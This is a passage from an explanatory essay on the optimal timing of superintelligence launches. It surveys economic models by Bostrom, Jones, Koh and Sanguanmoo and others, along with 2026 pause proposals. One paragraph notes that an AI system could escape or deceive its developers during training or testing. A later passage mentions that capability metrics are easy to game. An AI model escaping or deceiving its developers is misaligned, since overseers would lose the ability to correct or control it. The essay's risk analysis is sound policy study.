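The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%. If a safe launch had a one-in-ten chance of curing aging and otherwise changed nothing, the threshold would still be 77%, and at one in a hundred it would be 25%. The calculation treats every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining years, which suggests that each extra year is worth less to them than the one before. With his middle estimate of this effect, taken from studies of how people value longer lives, the threshold falls only to 93%.

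But nobody has to choose between now and never. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's formula for the best moment is

risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is people's yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ is their risk afterward. This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary mortality in place of the extinction hazard. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, people should launch when it reaches 19%, after about eight months. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years in the same situation.

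The 2.5% annual death rate makes this result look stronger than it is. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone faces the same risk of death every year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, about 0.8% of the population. The timing formula depends on how many people die during the next year of waiting, not on their life expectancy. At a launch risk of 20%, another year of safety research would save 160 million people on average, far more than the 62 million who would die in the meantime. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch is after 11 years, when the risk has fallen to about 6%. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it would still be years rather than months.

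### How fast safety improves

The best delay also depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula, with his 2.5% mortality, gives these waiting times:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
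| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate, since a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. In the bottom-left case, the best choice under the formula is to wait 14 years and then launch with a 69% chance that everyone dies, because by then the remaining danger falls too slowly for existing people to benefit from waiting longer.

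The pace of safety research will probably vary over time, and Bostrom divides it into phases. In phase 1, before anyone can build the dangerous system, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months (phase 2a), fast progress for about another year (2b), progress at roughly the phase 1 pace for a few years (2c) and very slow progress after that (2d).

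Suppose the launch risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for the first three months, 50% a year for the next 12, and 10% a year after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 40%, the best time to launch is after 15 months, when it has fallen to 5.6% or 11%, respectively. Only a much higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. At 80%, the best pause is three years.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it. In some of his scenarios, even speeding up development (phase 1) is worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

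The advice works only if the danger comes mostly from deployment. If a system could escape or deceive its developers during training or testing, much of the risk would come before the pause began. In Gan's framework, for example, training each stronger model carries a step risk. Moving quickly through phase 1 would also leave less time for slow measures, such as treaties and biological defenses, that don't benefit from access to the finished system.

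Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker starts out thinking that a launch risk of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% is equally likely, which makes the average 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its launch risk. Leaving aside any improvement between tests, a single pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, instead of setting a date in advance. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

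### Why impatience can work in either direction

One might expect people who discount the future to want superintelligence sooner. In Bostrom's model this depends on whether life gets better after a launch or only longer. The table shows the highest risk at which existing people should launch immediately, if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year:

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Life is as good as before | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
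|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% |

If a year of life is worth the same before and after the launch, a successful launch benefits people only by adding centuries to their lives. Discounting shrinks the value of those distant years, while an unsafe launch would take away the years just ahead, so impatient people wait longer. If the launch makes life much better, each year of delay also replaces a better year in the near future with an ordinary one, and impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. With these figures, the switch happens once life after the launch is about 23% better than before.

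### Whose interests set the date

Even among people alive today, the best date varies. Under the same formula without discounting, someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait four years for the risk to fall to 13%. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually bring the best date forward. An exception is the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. He rejects this view, partly because most hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

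Critics object that the choice of moral view settles the answer before any modeling. If only existing people matter (the person-affecting view) and only AI can save them from aging, a large gamble on AI is bound to look attractive. The critics add that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete answer, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. He argues that younger people who want AI sooner to save their parents roughly balance grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

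The paper leaves the impersonal view for future work, but a rough calculation shows how much that omission matters. Suppose a planner adds the value of future generations to Bostrom's model, with his 2.5% mortality, a background extinction hazard of 0.1% and the same 20% launch risk falling by a tenth a year:

| Future generations who count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
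| Eight billion people for 1,400 years | 6.6 years | 10% |
| Eight billion people for 14,000 years | 21 years | 2.2% |
| Eight billion people for 140,000 years | 28 years | 1.1% |

*Astronomical Waste* considers futures far longer than 140,000 years, but even a future of that length puts the best launch date within a year of the one Binder's rule recommends. Anyone who gives the impersonal view even modest weight in a mixture of views should therefore reject an almost immediate launch, unless they expect safety research to achieve very little.

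Another objection is that a launch could lead to something worse than everyone dying. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them dominate everyone else for centuries. Adding a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years as bad as the years in the good outcome are good would lower Bostrom's 97% threshold only to 96%, because each good century cancels a bad one in the calculation. Critics who think good years cannot offset extreme suffering would reject the method as well as the figure.

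Critics also complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. He agrees that such progress would lengthen the best delay. If better treatments cut mortality by 90%, the eight-month wait would grow to 24 years. With a ρ of 3% and life twice as good after the launch, the wait would be about four and a half years. Anti-aging drugs would make people much more willing to wait for safe AI, so speeding up that research may be one of the less controversial ways to reduce the pressure for an early launch.

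### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have mostly asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society decides how long to run it.

To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk come at once. The AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because at that point another 10% of consumption is worth a 1% risk of death. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six years of an average person's consumption. How quickly this ratio rises with consumption depends on η. If η is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise the ratio from six to ten, but if η is 2, an increase of 57% is enough.

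Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for permanent growth of 10% instead of 2%:

| η | Years to run the AI | Total extinction risk accepted | One-off risk accepted for faster growth | The same if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If the AI's risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody should run it at all, for any value of η in the table. When η is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would change little. With η at 2, infinite consumption would raise the acceptable one-off risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

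Longer lives have no such limit, which explains most of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's. Jones assumes 1% annual mortality and a 1% effective discount rate, so halving mortality raises the discounted value of a person's remaining life by a third. That gain alone justifies a 25% existential risk, even if growth is worthless.

In Jones's model, the effect of a lower discount rate on the acceptable risk depends on whether AI reduces mortality. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not improve health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes every future generation larger, and a patient planner values all those extra people.

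The 91% comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A patient planner who could wait for a safer launch would lose very little and would gain the same long lives at much lower risk. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out this option and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. It assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year but carries a 1% yearly existential risk, and that a six-month pause, during which the economy grows by 2% a year, lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause slightly lowers welfare, by up to roughly 0.4%, because people get rich later. It raises welfare by as much as 3.3% when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but later found an error in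 the code. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases where it originally was not. The model also ignores the possibility that AI lengthens lives, so it understates both what people lose by waiting and what they could gain from a safe launch.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They calculate the maximum risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept for growth of 30% instead of 1.75%. At a discount rate of 3%, this maximum is 45% if η is 1, but only 0.28% if η is 1.5 (their text misprints this as 0.0028%) and about 0.001% if η is 2. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and that a planner who cannot remove the risk may do best not to build the AI.

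The tiny percentages seem to come from a choice of units. The published results fit a model in which people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing, as if that amount were one dollar a year. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of about 16% at an η of 1.5 and 8% at an η of 2. Higher values of η still make people more cautious, but far less than in the published results.

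Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. With η at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner prefers 42 years of very fast growth followed by extinction to continued growth at the usual pace. Few people would accept that trade for their grandchildren. The result shows that a discount rate that looks ordinary for public projects can favor extinction when it is applied to later generations who would otherwise have lived.

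### Slowing down to learn

These models assume the planner knows the risk. In practice, people learn about a new technology partly by using it and partly by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a government should regulate a company that may know more than the government does and cares less about harm to others.

Suppose a technology comes in ten units that nobody can withdraw once deployed. There is an 80% chance that the technology is good, in which case each unit brings a benefit of 1 a year over the next ten years, and a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case each unit does damage of 10 a year. Deploying all ten units at once loses 120 on average. Deploying one unit, then adding the other nine after a year only if the technology proves good, gains about 53 on average. Waiting a year before deploying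 any units would gain 72 on average if it revealed just as reliably whether the technology is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a government should cap how far a company can expand in each period and raise the cap as evidence of safety comes in. This "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the authors consider. If the company chooses to stay below the limit, it is because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from its caution in either case. A tax could also slow the company down, but of the rules that give this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the government would never have a reason to abandon later.

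The result also holds when time allows people to make the technology safer. But the model has only one company, while AI developers have rivals, some of them in other countries. The model also has a regulator that can see and control how far the company goes, though much of what AI developers build is invisible from outside. Finally, it assumes that the company and society agree about which outcomes are good, even if they disagree about how much risk to take.

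### Why companies race

Competition can make AI developers move faster than any of them would like. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), companies divide their resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach human-level AI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk rises.

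When enough companies compete, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss from reaching the goal. Suppose a successful launch is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and a launch has a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner expects to lose 6.5. But if a rival will launch anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 15, while one that enters with an even chance of winning expects to lose about 11. Both would be better off if neither launched. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. Common rules would let them slow down without falling behind.

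Limiting AI companies' resources doesn't always reduce the risk. More resources per company bring human-level AI sooner. If there are few companies, they also lower the risk, because companies that expect to gain from a safe launch spend some of the money on safety. Once there are too many companies, extra resources raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with two or three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that mergers, binding promises to go slowly and a cautious public project can each help under some conditions.

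States have similar incentives. The value of keeping options open is normally a reason to delay a risky investment. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI even though both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. In Tan's model, each side fears that the other will develop advanced AI first, so keeping its options open is worth less than it would be without a rival.

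### Proposals to control the pace

By late 2026, heads of AI companies and members of Congress had made specific proposals. The Next Web reported in November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change over time. This proposal resembles both an adaptive speed limit and Bostrom's policy of launching only after good test results. Because it would bind all developers, it could also ease the pressure to race, if they kept to it.

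OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If so, AI could become more dangerous while perplexity stayed within the limit. The speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model avoids this problem only because their regulator can observe what it needs to control.

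The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In Binder's model, a permanent ban could be the best policy only if the background hazard fell toward zero, because any constant danger from other sources would eventually destroy humanity. If legislators repealed the ban once the risk was low enough, it would work as a delay, and its value would depend on what researchers achieved in the meantime and on whether anyone could judge when to end it.

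Bostrom doubts that this would be easy. The people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may do the same. He also worries that strict worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue, and might require control that leads to tyranny.

The opposite danger is that developers evade the delay. In the running example, a ten-year delay lowers the launch risk from 20% to 7% if everyone obeys. Suppose that a developer who cheated would instead launch in secret with a 40% risk, because it was less careful and could not ask outsiders for help. The delay then lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the chance of such a launch is below about 39%. An exemption for military projects could have a similar effect, since it would move the work to places with more secrecy and less oversight.

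A pause on training new models could also allow computing power to build up. If the computing power available for running AI kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, developers would have about 16 times as much after three years. They could then make several years' progress very quickly once the pause ended, with little time to learn from the weaker systems in between. During a longer pause, ordinary computers might become powerful enough to run dangerous models, which would make any later limit almost impossible to enforce. An agreement that also covered chips and data centers would reduce this danger, but it would be harder to negotiate and would give up more of the benefits of existing AI.

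The least disruptive pause would be for the leading developer to wait until a competitor catches up, which requires no new law. Bostrom notes that leads are currently only a few months long. In the first fast phase of the earlier example, a three-month pause would cut the launch risk by 44%. At the ordinary rate, where the risk falls by a tenth a year, the same pause would cut it by less than 3%, so a company that paused too early would use up its lead with little reduction in risk.

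If safe superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would lose at most 62 million lives. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. Even on the person-affecting view, then, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points, and a smaller reduction is enough if AI would take years to cure aging or would never cure it. If safety research stalled during the delay, those lives would be lost without any reduction in risk.
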